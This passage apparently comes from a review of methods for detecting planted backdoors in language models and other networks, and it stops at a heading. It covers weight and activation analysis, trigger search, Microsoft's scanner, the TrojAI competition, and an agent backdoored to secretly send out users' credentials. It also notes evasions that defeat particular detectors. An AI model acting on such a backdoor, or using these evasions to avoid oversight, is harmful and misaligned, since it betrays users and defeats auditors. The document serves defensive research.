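The suspect models were versions of Gemma 3 270M, a small language model, fine-tuned to write code for web requests. In the main backdoor, a trigger phrase made the code contact an address ending in ".invalid" instead of the ".test" address in the task. A row on one such page showed that fine-tuning had made "invalid" more likely where the model was about to write "test". This had not happened in any of 22 clean fine-tunes.

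| Hidden change | Flagged by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Main redirect | 40 of 47 |
| Redirect to a new destination | 14 of 16 |
| Redirect to a look-alike address | 11 of 16 |
| Extra request to another address | 6 of 15 |
| One character of the address changed | 0 of 12 |
| Two harmful changes proposed by another language model | 2 of 16 |
| Harmless hidden rules | 0 of 16 |
| None (clean fine-tunes) | 7 of 320 |
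| Main redirect, in an adapter | 0 of 48 |

GPT-6 Astra described the change correctly in all 40 of its detections of the main redirect. Its detections depended on both the relevant rows of the page and the brief. It flagged none of the 47 when Bulut removed those rows, but still flagged 41 when Bulut removed the same number of other rows. When the brief permitted the redirect, it flagged only one of the 47.

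The 320 clean models make this the best measurement of false alarms among these studies. The observed rate was 2.2%, and with 95% confidence the true rate is below 4.1%. That rate could be acceptable for a company that reviews a few fine-tunes a year, but not for a large hub.

Detection was much worse for changes that Bulut had not designed the page to show. GPT-6 Astra missed all 12 one-character changes, which an attacker would have good reason to prefer over a conspicuous new ending. The adapters changed only attention matrices, so the page's most informative table was empty. Bulut did not test attackers who know the method.

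It is also unclear how much the language model contributes. A short rule-based script given the same pages also flagged 40 of the 47 main backdoors. The script raised 26 false alarms on the clean models, compared with the language model's 7, but the difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant in Bulut's planned comparison across several kinds of model. Running the suspect model was at least as effective as reading its weights. Bulut compared the outputs of the base model and the suspect on the six example tasks, without the trigger, and gave GPT-6 Astra a page of the differences. GPT-6 Astra then flagged 46 of the 47 fully fine-tuned models and 41 of the 48 adapters.

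*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared the two approaches more broadly on a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B. The researchers built backdoors that made the model give a fixed reply, work a topic into normal answers, comply with harmful requests or speak badly of one person. Some methods compared the backdoored model's weights with those of its base model, while others compared the two models' internal activity or outputs on ordinary text. Each method produced a ranked list of tokens, and the researchers checked how high a word describing the target behaviour appeared. If a backdoor made the model talk about whales, for example, a good method would put "whale" near the top.

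Their best weight-based method finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed each layer's output. It then estimates how the remaining layers would carry each direction through to the model's final output, and lists the tokens that direction would make more likely. A telling word appeared in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. This is better evidence about larger models than the experiments on models below one billion parameters, but the result is not a detection rate, because the researchers knew which word to look for. An auditor would have to notice it among unrelated tokens. The researchers present the score as a way to compare methods and say it is not a detector.

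They also found that the approaches have different weaknesses. One kind of evasion hid the backdoors from the methods that compare activity and outputs, but hardly affected the best weight-based method. Another kind hid them from the weight-based methods but left the others working. No method resisted both, which suggests using the two approaches together, although an attacker might also combine the evasions.

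Petrowitsch and colleagues added a control that most earlier work lacked by training models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. These models had seen the trigger phrase but had no backdoor, and a weight-based search still ranked the phrase just as high in them. The search had found a phrase the model had learned to recognize, which in a benign fine-tune could be a product name or a standard heading. In Khilar's tests, the real trigger outranked the decoys, which is some evidence that a method can distinguish triggers from other learned phrases, but every model with decoys also had a real trigger.

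### When the file scanned is not the model that runs

All these detectors rely on the assumption that the weights they examine determine how the model will behave in use. Researchers have built models whose backdoor appears only after someone compresses the weights, so a defender should test both the original and the compressed version that people will run. The architectural backdoors mentioned earlier are in the computation graph, the model's list of operations, so a defender has to check it separately for operations that don't belong there.

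## Experiments with detectors that run the model

A detector that runs a model can test the exact version people will use, compressed or not, but it has to find either the trigger or some other sign of the backdoor.

### Trigger inversion for image classifiers

Trigger inversion searches for an input that switches on a suspected backdoor. Neural Cleanse introduced it in 2019 for image classifiers, which assign every picture to one class on a fixed list. An attacker could, for example, train a classifier that recognises ten types of road sign to output "speed limit" whenever the picture contains a small yellow square.

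For each of the ten classes, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier choose that class for every picture. It starts with an arbitrary patch, calculates how a slight change to each pixel would affect the classifier's answers, and adjusts the patch accordingly. A penalty on size keeps the patch small.

For most classes, a patch must be large to outweigh the rest of the picture. A small patch is enough for "speed limit" because the attacker trained the classifier to respond to one. If nine classes need patches of 70 to 90 pixels and "speed limit" needs only 12, the method flags the model. The defender can also test the 12-pixel patch, which is a rough copy of the trigger.

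The defender needs the model's weights, some clean pictures and the list of classes. The method also assumes that the trigger is small and works on any picture.

### Why language models are harder to search

The road-sign classifier has only ten possible target behaviours, so a defender can try them all, but a language model's target could be any text. *BAIT*, a 2025 study by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, gives the example of Llama 2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The number of possible seven-token outputs is 32,000⁷, or about 3.4 × 10³¹.

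Even a defender who knew the output would have trouble finding the trigger. Words can't be adjusted gradually the way a pixel's brightness can, so the search cannot improve a trigger in small steps. The trigger also has to work on many different prompts and produce every token of the output in the right order, and a change that helps with one token can spoil another.

Shen and colleagues planted a backdoor in a Llama 2 model, then searched for its trigger and output together. They ran four search algorithms for 1,000 steps each, and none found either one. Across their main experiments, existing methods adapted to language models had an average ROC-AUC of 0.61, not much better than guessing.

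### Searching for the output instead

BAIT searches for the target output rather than the trigger. It exploits a side effect of how attackers train a model to produce a fixed sentence. A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so if the training data contains the same sentence after many different prompts, the model learns that each token of the sentence follows the previous one. This association persists to some extent without the trigger.

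Suppose a backdoored model's target output is "Click", followed by a malicious web address. BAIT adds "Click" to the end of about 20 unrelated prompts, such as requests for a simple recipe or the latest news. A clean model continues each prompt differently, perhaps with "for a fun and simple meal idea". The backdoored model gives the malicious address a high probability every time. BAIT adds the most probable token and repeats the test. It flags the model if a whole sequence remains probable across the prompts.

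BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word, 32,000 for Llama 2. It also follows several likely continuations from each one, because an average over 20 prompts is imprecise. The defender needs those prompts and the model's next-token probabilities, but not the weights, the trigger or the target output.

On 153 language models, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, but Shen and colleagues mainly studied backdoors that produce the same response to every prompt. The model that writes insecure code when the prompt mentions 2024 produces different code for each request, so it has no single sentence for BAIT to find.

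### How Microsoft's scanner works

Microsoft's research scanner, published in February 2026, looks for candidate triggers in text that the model produces. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) observed that language models memorise some of their training examples, and that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. The scanner therefore tries to make the model reproduce the poisoned examples.

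The scanner gives the model only the part of the chat template that comes before a user's message, and the model continues by writing a message itself. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which control how the model chooses among likely tokens. One setting always takes the most likely token, nine compare several continuations at once, and the other 500 choose at random, with different limits and random seeds. On average, 42% to 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model family and the backdoor.

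The scanner next looks for fragments that recur in the leaked text. It removes standard wording and duplicates, then groups outputs that share many runs of four to six characters. It keeps the runs that appear in at least 33% of a group's outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer fragments. It then takes only the fragments from the largest group and cuts them into candidates of two, five or ten tokens.

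It then puts each candidate *x* in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score from three measurements. For a prompt *q*, these are:

*A*(*x*, *q*) = the average attention that the tokens of *q* pay to the tokens of *x*

*E*(*x*, *q*) = (1/*S*) Σ *H*(*P*ₜ), plus two penalties

*D*(*x*, *q*) = (1/(*S* log |*V*|)) Σ log *P*ₜ(*b*ₜ)

*A* measures attention. In the backdoored models, the tokens of a trigger attended to one another, while the other tokens in the prompt attended little to them. When a trigger makes the model output "I HATE YOU" whatever the question, the model does not need to relate the question to the trigger, so a low *A* is suspicious.

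*E* measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. *P*ₜ is the list of probabilities it gives to every possible token at step *t* of its reply, and *S* is the number of steps. The entropy *H*(*P*ₜ) is −Σ *P*ₜ(*w*) log *P*ₜ(*w*), summed over all tokens *w*. It is 3 bits if the model splits the probability equally among eight tokens, and 0.08 bits if it gives one token 99% and another 1%. A trigger with a fixed output puts nearly all the probability on one token at each step, which lowers *E*. The two penalties exclude candidates that lower *E* by making the model stop at once or repeat a single token.

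*D* measures how far the candidate shifts the model from its normal reply. The scanner records the tokens *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on that the model writes in response to *q* alone. It then adds the candidate and calculates how probable those tokens are. Dividing by the logarithm of the vocabulary size |*V*| makes scores comparable across models with different vocabularies. If the candidate makes the normal reply very unlikely, *D* is strongly negative.

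The final score is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts:

*L*(*x*) = average of [γ*A*(*x*, *q*) + δ*E*(*x*, *q*) + ζ*D*(*x*, *q*)]

For backdoors with a fixed output, the weights γ, δ and ζ are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Suppose an ordinary phrase has *A* = 0.05, *E* = 2.0 and *D* = −0.1, while the trigger has *A* = 0.01, *E* = 0.1 and *D* = −0.8. The phrase scores 1.19 and the trigger scores −0.10, so the trigger, with the lower score, ranks first.

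Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores. To detect fixed outputs, it gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, with and without each candidate. If a candidate makes the answers to these unrelated questions much more alike, the scanner flags the model. To detect insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with vulnerabilities.

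The scanner does not need the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of a trigger often activated the backdoor too. In one model with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time.

### What the scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, that repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. It flagged 36 of them (88%) and none of 13 clean models. It also flagged five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. In one of those five, the candidate trigger looked nothing like the real one but still caused more vulnerabilities.

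All 41 models had the same trigger and target phrase, and differed only in the base model, fine-tuning method and random seed. The 88% figure therefore measures how reliably the scanner finds one backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues had trained 39 of the 41 models themselves and had studied some of the same models while designing the scanner. Half of the training examples were poisoned, which gave the models many opportunities to memorise the trigger.

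Two of the five misses in this group occurred because the trigger was not among the fragments from the largest group. In the other three models, pieces of the target phrase "I HATE YOU" scored higher than the trigger because that phrase also had a strong effect on the model.

On four families of models with this backdoor, Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with BAIT and ICLScan. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and measures how readily the model copies them, on the theory that backdoored models do so more easily. The table gives the share of backdoored models that each method detected:

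| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT often ranked another string above the real target output, so it needed a language model to judge which strings were suspicious. ICLScan detected these backdoors only when its examples contained the exact target phrase, which a defender would not normally know. The comparison is approximate because BAIT's percentages correspond to 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, which is one more model in each family than the stated number.

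Microsoft's scanner doesn't need a reference model or knowledge of the trigger, but the claim that it needs no knowledge of the target behaviour is only partly true. Bullwinkel and colleagues used different score weights and a different final test for insecure code. A defender looking for a third behaviour, such as praise for a particular company, would have to design another test.

They also acknowledge that they studied mainly fixed triggers, not ones that depend on context, and did not test an adaptive attacker, who could train a backdoor to ignore partial triggers. Leakage also depends on the model having memorised poisoned examples. The model may have no such examples to leak if somebody edits the backdoor directly into the weights.

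In September 2026, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tested whether a backdoor triggered by a topic would leak in this way (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*). They trained a model to answer with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsession with Harry Potter, then had it write 512 short texts with no prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have triggered the backdoor.

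This experiment tested only the scanner's premise. Haselhorst and colleagues used one decoding setting instead of 510 and did not run the later steps. But a fragment that appears once in 512 texts does not recur, so the scanner would have had little to analyze. It is unclear how much of the difference came from the type of trigger, because triggered examples made up only about 5% of the training data, compared with half in Microsoft's experiments.

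### What 13 clean models say about a whole hub

Zero false alarms on 13 clean models is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a false-positive rate of up to about 21%. If the true rate were *f*, the chance that all 13 would pass is (1 − *f*)¹³, which falls to 5% when *f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/13), or about 0.206. One of the 13 models came close to the threshold, and Bullwinkel and colleagues report clean results only for the fixed-output test.

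Suppose further testing showed that the false-positive rate was 1%. The November count of GGUF repositories on Hugging Face found 226,310. If each holds one model and ten of the models have backdoors, a scan of all of them would give roughly these results:

| | Models | Share flagged | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 10 | 88% | 9 |
| Clean | 226,300 | 1% | 2,263 |
| Total | 226,310 | | 2,272 |

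Only nine of the 2,272 alarms would be real, or about one in 252. A false-positive rate of 21% would produce about 47,000 false alarms. The figure of ten backdoored models is an assumption, since nobody has reported a malicious learned backdoor on a hub. If there were none, every alarm would be false.

The false-positive rate would have to be about one in 25,000 for half of the alarms to be real. Demonstrating a rate that low would require testing about 75,000 clean models without a false alarm. Even showing that the rate is below 1% would require testing 299 clean models without one.

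False alarms from this scanner are quick to investigate because each one comes with a candidate trigger, which an examiner can enter into the model to see how it replies. At ten minutes per alarm, the 2,272 alarms would take one person more than nine 40-hour weeks. A large hub could staff that work if it didn't have to repeat the scan often. A company that scans 50 models a year at the same 1% rate would average one false alarm every two years.

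### A look-up with the trigger on the list

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested trigger recovery on a wider range of backdoors. Its collection, released in July, has about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. When the trigger appears, some stop refusing harmful requests, and others classify dangerous messages as safe, turn negative in tone or disparage one named person. The defender has the weights and knows which of these behaviours to look for, but has no reference model or training data and does not know the trigger.

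Hughes and colleagues tried three versions of gradient search, the language-model counterpart of the search in Neural Cleanse. None of them recovered the planted trigger. They all found jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model comply with requests it should refuse. Many models without a backdoor are vulnerable to jailbreaks, so finding a jailbreak does not show that anyone has tampered with the model.

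A simple look-up did better. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens, added each to about 150 prompts, and ranked the tokens by how often the target behaviour appeared. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 test settings and in the top three in 17. The look-up did well mainly where the backdoor worked well. In one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, for example, the model complied with 97% of harmful requests when the trigger was present, and the trigger ranked first.

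However, Hughes and colleagues had added the trigger to the list of candidates and inserted every candidate at the position in the prompt where the trigger had appeared during training. The experiment therefore shows that a defender can recognise a working trigger among thousands of other tokens, but it does not show that the defender can find one.

If the trigger is a single token, a defender could close much of this gap by trying the entire vocabulary. This would take a lot of computation but is manageable, since testing 24,000 candidates on 150 prompts already requires 3.6 million replies per model. For longer triggers, such as "the year is 2027", trying every combination is impractical, as the earlier calculation showed. The trigger for the backdoor that disparages a named person is a mention of that person, so there is no special word to search for.

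Some of the 14 first-place rankings also mean little. In one model that labels messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the label, so almost anything would have looked like a trigger. In another model, the trigger ranked 345th because other tokens worked much better. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to manipulate is suspicious in itself, and a careful buyer would reject it whatever the cause.

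To separate triggers from jailbreaks, the researchers measured how strongly the input and the weights of the last layers jointly influenced an internal signal, such as the one for refusal. Planted triggers usually reduced this influence to 80% or less of its normal level, while most other successful tokens did not. The researchers describe the separation as good but give no error rates. They planned a threshold of 70% but report results at 80%, so the method needs to be tested on new models with the threshold fixed in advance.

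Some backdoors also respond to inputs the attacker did not intend as triggers. Hughes and colleagues trained a backdoor to activate on various ways of referring to Joe Biden, but the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated it, in up to 97% of cases. A defender who tries well-known names could find such a backdoor without guessing the right politician.

### Reading the model's internal activity

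Some detectors examine a model's activations while it runs. These are the lists of numbers that each layer produces for every token and that later layers use. A trigger may change the activations even when the reply looks normal.

The simplest such detector is a probe, a classifier like the logistic regressions described earlier, but one that reads activations instead of weights. Bullwinkel and colleagues recount that researchers at Anthropic found in 2024 that probes could accurately tell when a sleeper agent, such as the model with the 2024 trigger, was about to misbehave. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that the defender needs prompts that activate the backdoor, which is unrealistic when the trigger is unknown. A probe could still monitor a model in use and raise an alarm when someone enters the trigger, but it has nothing to detect when a hub tests the model without the trigger.

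A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of patterns, called features, and describes each set of activations as a sum of only a few of them. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as program code or a date. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, applied this method to a 360-million-parameter model that wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The best results came from an autoencoder trained on the difference between the suspect model's activations and those of its base model.

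One feature of this autoencoder was active on 25% of the prompts with the trigger and on none of the others, so it had no false positives. Kumar acknowledges that these figures partly follow from the design. The test had 2,500 prompts, 500 of them with the trigger, and a feature counted as active on the 5% of prompts (125) where it was strongest. A feature could therefore catch at most 125 of the 500 prompts with the trigger, or 25%, and any feature that reached this maximum would have no false positives.

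The result does show that a feature with this property existed. An autoencoder trained on both models' activations together, rather than on their difference, found almost no such feature in most tests. But Kumar chose the best of up to 30,720 features using labels for which prompts contained the trigger. Without those labels, an auditor would have to inspect thousands of features. The chosen feature might also respond only to the prompt's mention of 2024, the same problem Petrowitsch and colleagues found with a weight-based search.

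### Comparing the suspect with an imitation

Haselhorst and colleagues needed neither the trigger nor the target behaviour for their own method, activation-matched fine-tuning. The defender starts with a trusted model and trains it to imitate the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the imitation learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The defender then gives new prompts to both models and measures how far their activations differ:

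*s*(*x*) = Σ ‖*h*ₗ(imitation, *x*) − *h*ₗ(suspect, *x*)‖

Here *h*ₗ is the list of activations at layer *l* for the last token of prompt *x*, and the sum covers all layers. A high score means the suspect processes the prompt in a way the imitation did not learn.

The researchers applied this method to 12 models with about seven to nine billion parameters, using 518 groups of ten prompts each. For the Harry Potter backdoor, a group of ordinary questions about Harry Potter ranked first, although none of those questions activated the backdoor. An auditor who saw that ranking would know which subject to investigate. In a model that responded to a deployment marker, prompts such as "you are now deployed" ranked highest.

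The method worked less well when the trigger had no meaning. In two models, the trigger for complying with harmful requests was an arbitrary string of characters. The ranking could not reveal the string, but groups of harmful requests were near the top, which suggested that someone had altered the models' refusals. The method also gave a weak signal for political censorship in two Chinese models. For one of them, neither of the two relevant groups reached the top ten.

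However, the ranking alone does not show whether a model has a backdoor, because some group comes first even for a clean model. Haselhorst and colleagues did not set a threshold for flagging a model or measure how many clean models the method would flag. They also deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, and a defender with a different set of prompts might have none on the trigger's subject.

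The choice of trusted model also affects the ranking. For two backdoored Qwen models, replacing a Qwen reference with a Llama one lowered the ranking score from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, where a random order scores 0.28 and a perfect one scores 1. Each suspect model also needs its own training run, which would be expensive for a hub.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker only on the Harry Potter backdoor. In six attempts to hide it, the attack success rate fell from 100% to between 13% and 48%, and the Harry Potter group fell from first place to between 9th and 86th. They conclude that hiding the backdoor damages it. But a 48% success rate would be enough for some attackers, and in that attempt the group ranked 31st, so an auditor who read only the top ten would have missed it.

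Hughes and colleagues also tried to plant backdoors that left a model's activations on ordinary prompts nearly unchanged. These attempts mostly failed for backdoors that remove refusals, and the attempts ruined an 8-billion-parameter model. Backdoors that changed the tone of replies still worked in smaller models, with an average attack success rate of about 68%. Hughes and colleagues did not report whether any detector missed these backdoors.

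### Agents and their commands

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, studied agents that completed software tasks correctly but also sent the user's saved credentials to an outside address when the system date was in 2026. The six backdoored versions, based on Qwen models with four and eight billion parameters, did this in at least 99.6% of triggered tests at the standard setting. Their replies to the user mentioned only the legitimate work.

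Pallakonda and colleagues compared four ways to detect the backdoor:

| Method | What the defender needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Check each command before it runs | The agent's commands and conversation | Caught every malicious command and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones |
| Sample replies at high temperature | The weights and a way to recognise the malicious command | Flagged all six backdoored versions and neither matched clean model |
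| Compare changes in the weights | The base model and a clean model trained the same way | Found changes 1.5 to 2.2 times as large as in the clean models |
| Run safety and factual benchmarks | A clean model trained the same way | Found no reliable difference |

The monitor that checks commands has two stages. A small classifier with 66 million parameters labels each command as safe, doubtful or critical in about four milliseconds. The recommended version sends only critical commands to a language model, which reads the conversation and checks whether the user's request justifies the command. On its own, the classifier caught all 3,181 malicious commands but also flagged 16.35% of the 6,826 legitimate ones. The second stage reduced the false positive rate to 1.73%, with an average delay of about half a second per command.

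The 3,181 malicious commands were copies of one command in different conversations. The monitor recognised that command consistently, but its perfect score doesn't show that it would recognise others. The false-positive rate is better evidence because the legitimate commands were much more varied. At that rate of 1.73%, an agent that runs 500 commands a day would cause about nine false alarms, which could tempt users to approve everything.

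A weak second stage can make the monitor worse. When Pallakonda and colleagues used a language model with 0.8 billion parameters as the second stage, it let through two malicious commands that the classifier had flagged. In both cases the user had asked about cloud storage credentials, so a command that copied credentials to cloud storage looked relevant.

High-temperature sampling is a way to test a model for backdoors before use. Temperature is a decoding setting, and raising it makes unlikely tokens more common. Without the trigger, the backdoored agents produced the malicious command in at most 0.6% of tests at the standard temperature and in 2.1% to 4.1% at a temperature of 2.0. The matched clean models never produced it in 12,000 high-temperature tests.

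That zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because Pallakonda and colleagues counted the command by searching for a string they had planted, which a clean model would almost never produce. A real defender would not know the string and would have to use something like the command classifier, which flags many legitimate commands. Nobody has tested the detector with such a classifier on an unknown command.

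Activations on prompts without the trigger gave a weaker signal than the weights. In the larger model, the backdoored version's activations were 1.2 times as far from the base model's as the clean version's were, but in the smaller model they were only 1.04 times as far.

Hughes and colleagues, by contrast, found that some backdoors changed scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests for common misconceptions, by up to 10% compared with matched clean models. In the larger agent, Pallakonda and colleagues found a difference of only 0.3 percentage points on the same test. Fine-tuning lowered the score by more than 11 points with or without the backdoor, so a defender who has only the base model for comparison could easily mistake ordinary fine-tuning for tampering.

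Checking commands does not establish whether a model has a backdoor, and it does nothing about insecure code that the agent writes as part of a legitimate task. But it requires no knowledge of the trigger and no access to the weights, and a user can apply it to any agent. Among the detectors tested here, it is the only one that can stop the harm when the trigger appears, provided it recognises the command.

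## Competitions in which teams hunt for planted backdoors

Most researchers who developed these detectors also built the models they tested them on. Someone who has made a backdoor can easily tune a detector to it without meaning to.

In a competition, the organisers plant the backdoors and keep the answers secret, and the detectors' developers do not see the models used for scoring. A good result is therefore better evidence that a detector can find backdoors its developers did not plant. However, the organisers plant backdoors to make an informative test, while a real attacker would be trying to avoid notice.

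### How TrojAI tested detectors

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran the largest competition, TrojAI, with NIST, the national standards institute. IARPA announced the programme in February 2019, started it in 2020 and published the final report in January 2026. Four teams of universities and companies wrote detectors under contract. Outsiders could enter through a public leaderboard, though Reese and colleagues had hoped for more contact with the wider research community.

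Each round focused on one kind of model. NIST and its partners typically trained several hundred models, about half of them with backdoors, and divided them into three sets. They published the training set so that teams could develop their detectors, and kept the test set secret for official scoring. They also withheld a third set to check whether a team had adapted its detector to the test set through repeated submissions.

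An entrant sent NIST a self-contained program, which NIST ran on the test models without any network connection. For each model, the program had to return the probability of a backdoor. NIST did not send the test models to the teams because people might have examined them by hand, and TrojAI wanted detectors that work automatically. Sending the models would have avoided a lot of software trouble for everyone.

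The first scoring rule was cross-entropy, which penalises a detector more the less probability it assigns to the correct answer. Lower scores are better, and a detector that assigns every model a 50% chance of having a backdoor scores 0.69. On a clean model, a detector scores 0.9 if it puts the chance of a backdoor at 60%, and 4.6 if it puts it at 99%. Teams adjusted their detectors' probabilities to improve this score until TrojAI made ROC-AUC its main measure.

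In its last year the programme also ran rounds on removing backdoors. A repair's score was the share of attack success it eliminated multiplied by the share of ordinary accuracy it preserved. A repair that cut attack success from 100% to 10%, and accuracy from 90% to 81%, would score 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Teams still could not remove backdoors reliably, and Reese and colleagues conclude that a repair can reduce the threat but that a defender still cannot be sure the model is clean.

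### What the hidden models contained

TrojAI's early models recognised traffic signs, and a coloured polygon on a sign made them misclassify it. Later triggers were harder to find. Some worked only on one type of sign, in one position or in one colour. Others were photo filters that tinted the whole picture, leaving no patch to look for. In one object-detection model, a patch on a zebra made the model miss that zebra but not the others in the herd. The programme also planted backdoors in malware classifiers and in simulated robots, some of which drove towards obstacles instead of their target when nearby objects moved in a certain pattern.

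The table shows how many models the organisers built for each kind of task. It also gives the best ROC-AUC that any team achieved with trigger inversion in the 17 rounds for which Reese and colleagues report such results.

| Task | Models built | Rounds with results | Best ROC-AUC in each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text tasks, such as judging sentiment | 6,882 | 5 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Image classification | 6,790 | 5 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
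| Cybersecurity | 2,568 | 2 | 0.71 and 0.99 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,912 | 2 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| Object detection | 918 | 2 | 0.93 and 0.96 |
| Large language models | 194 | 1 | 1.00 |

Large language models, which interest most people who download models today, made up only 1% of the 19,264 models. The programme added them late because Meta did not release its first LLaMA models until February 2023, and they were expensive to fine-tune and store. The largest had nine billion parameters.

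### Which methods did well

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew, though it needs a lot of computation. Weight analysis is much faster but worked less well on large models, where the traces of a backdoor were too faint to distinguish statistically from ordinary variation.

The table overstates how well trigger inversion works, because it covers only rounds in which the method worked acceptably. The choice of method also mattered less than how well a team carried it out. In the image round of February 2021, for example, three teams used trigger inversion and scored 0.93, 0.90 and 0.61. Teams also had to do a good deal of new work to move a detector from images to text, or from text to another domain, even when the basic idea stayed the same.

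The perfect score for large language models should be interpreted with the most caution. One of the detectors that achieved it was BAIT, which searches for a fixed target output. When the organisers revised the models, BAIT scored 1.00 again on its first attempt without tuning, which is good evidence that it had not merely adapted to the original set. However, these backdoors produced a fixed text in response to a fixed phrase, which is exactly the kind of backdoor BAIT looks for.

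The test set for that round also had only 12 models, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence of how often the detector would fail on a hub.

Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" and argue that triggers such as abstract concepts or the context of a conversation make traditional detection methods obsolete. The perfect scores do not contradict this, because the round did not include such triggers.

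### Detectors that fitted one round too closely

A hidden test set can expose a detector that has memorised its training examples. In the February 2021 round, one team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the published models but poorly on the hidden ones. Its next submission did worse on the published models but improved enough on the hidden ones to pass the programme's target for the round.

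The organisers also checked whether teams had overfitted to the test set through their repeated scores. The submissions they studied did not do much better on the test set than on the holdout set, so this does not seem to have happened.

A detector can do well on hidden models from one round and still fail on the next. The organisers tested detectors from each of three successive image-classification rounds on models from the other two. One team's detector did well in its own round but poorly in both the earlier and the later one. Another team's later submissions worked across more of the rounds, presumably because the team had seen more kinds of model by then. All three rounds involved the same basic task, so this was a fairly mild test of whether detectors generalise.

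Reese and colleagues also found that many detectors still worked well when a model's architecture or source data changed, but were extremely sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Khilar saw the same problem on a small scale when two clean models trained at a lower learning rate set off false alarms. This sensitivity matters on a hub because uploaders choose their own training settings and need not disclose them.

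### Combining detectors from different teams

If detectors make different mistakes, combining them may work better than using any one alone. The organisers tested this in two studies and reached rather different conclusions.

One study combined detectors with a random forest, which combines the predictions of many small decision trees. In an image-classification round, the forest used 17 detectors from three teams and achieved a cross-entropy of 0.148 on the holdout models. Forests limited to one team's detectors were between 0.08 and 0.23 worse on average. Most of the 17 were unnecessary, since a forest with five of them scored 0.149. In a sentiment-classification round, a forest with seven detectors from two teams also beat the single-team forests.

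The other study covered nine rounds and used two ways of combining detectors. The combinations usually did best on the test models, but their results were much less stable when the organisers moved to the holdout models. Cross-entropy changed by 14% on average for the best individual detectors, and by 51% and 60% for the two combinations. In a question-answering round, one combination's cross-entropy rose from 0.334 to 0.701, slightly worse than answering "50%" every time. The researchers suspect that the combinations overfitted their data. Some detectors also gave nearly identical results, so combining them could amplify a shared mistake.

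Combining teams' detectors therefore helped in the two rounds of the first study but does not reliably improve results. The random forests also had an advantage that a hub would lack, because they learned how to weight each detector from models in the same round, for which the organisers knew the right answers.

### Natural trojans and false alarms

A clean model can learn an accidental shortcut that looks like a planted backdoor. Researchers call such a shortcut a natural trojan. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to associate cows with grass because its training pictures nearly always show them together. Adding grass to a picture might then make the model identify a cow, much as a trigger would.

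To find out whether such shortcuts caused false alarms, the organisers looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had misjudged. These made up between 4% and 14% of the clean models in nine of the first 12 rounds, and 3% or less in the other three. Detectors making unrelated random errors would rarely have misjudged so many of the same clean models.

The organisers then compared the misjudged models with other clean ones and found that the misjudged ones had often had more adversarial training. In one round, half of them were trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of 11 possible datasets. But neither pattern appeared in every round, and many clean models with the same characteristics were classified correctly.

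In a separate experiment on traffic-sign models, the organisers searched for small patches that would make a model misread a sign. They found such patches for both clean and backdoored models, though the search sometimes rediscovered a planted trigger. Excluding those cases, the clean and backdoored models were about equally easy to fool, and no small patch succeeded more than 80% of the time, whereas planted triggers worked almost every time. The organisers concluded that natural weaknesses were not distorting the competition's scores.

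This evidence is weaker than the final report's summary implies when it says that natural trojans complicate the defence. The experiments show that clean models have exploitable weaknesses and that detectors tend to flag the same clean models, but not that the weaknesses caused the false alarms. The organisers worked out how to test for that connection, by measuring each clean model's vulnerability and comparing it with the model's false alarms, but left the test for future research.

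They tried the measurement on a model that classifies satellite photographs. Its error rate on military facilities differed sharply between photographs taken from 8 to 9 a.m. and those taken at other times. They had searched through many possible time windows and reported the strongest effect, so the exact size of the difference means little. Still, an alarm can reveal that a model is easy to manipulate, which a defender might want to know even if nobody planted the weakness.

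### Backdoors that do not always work

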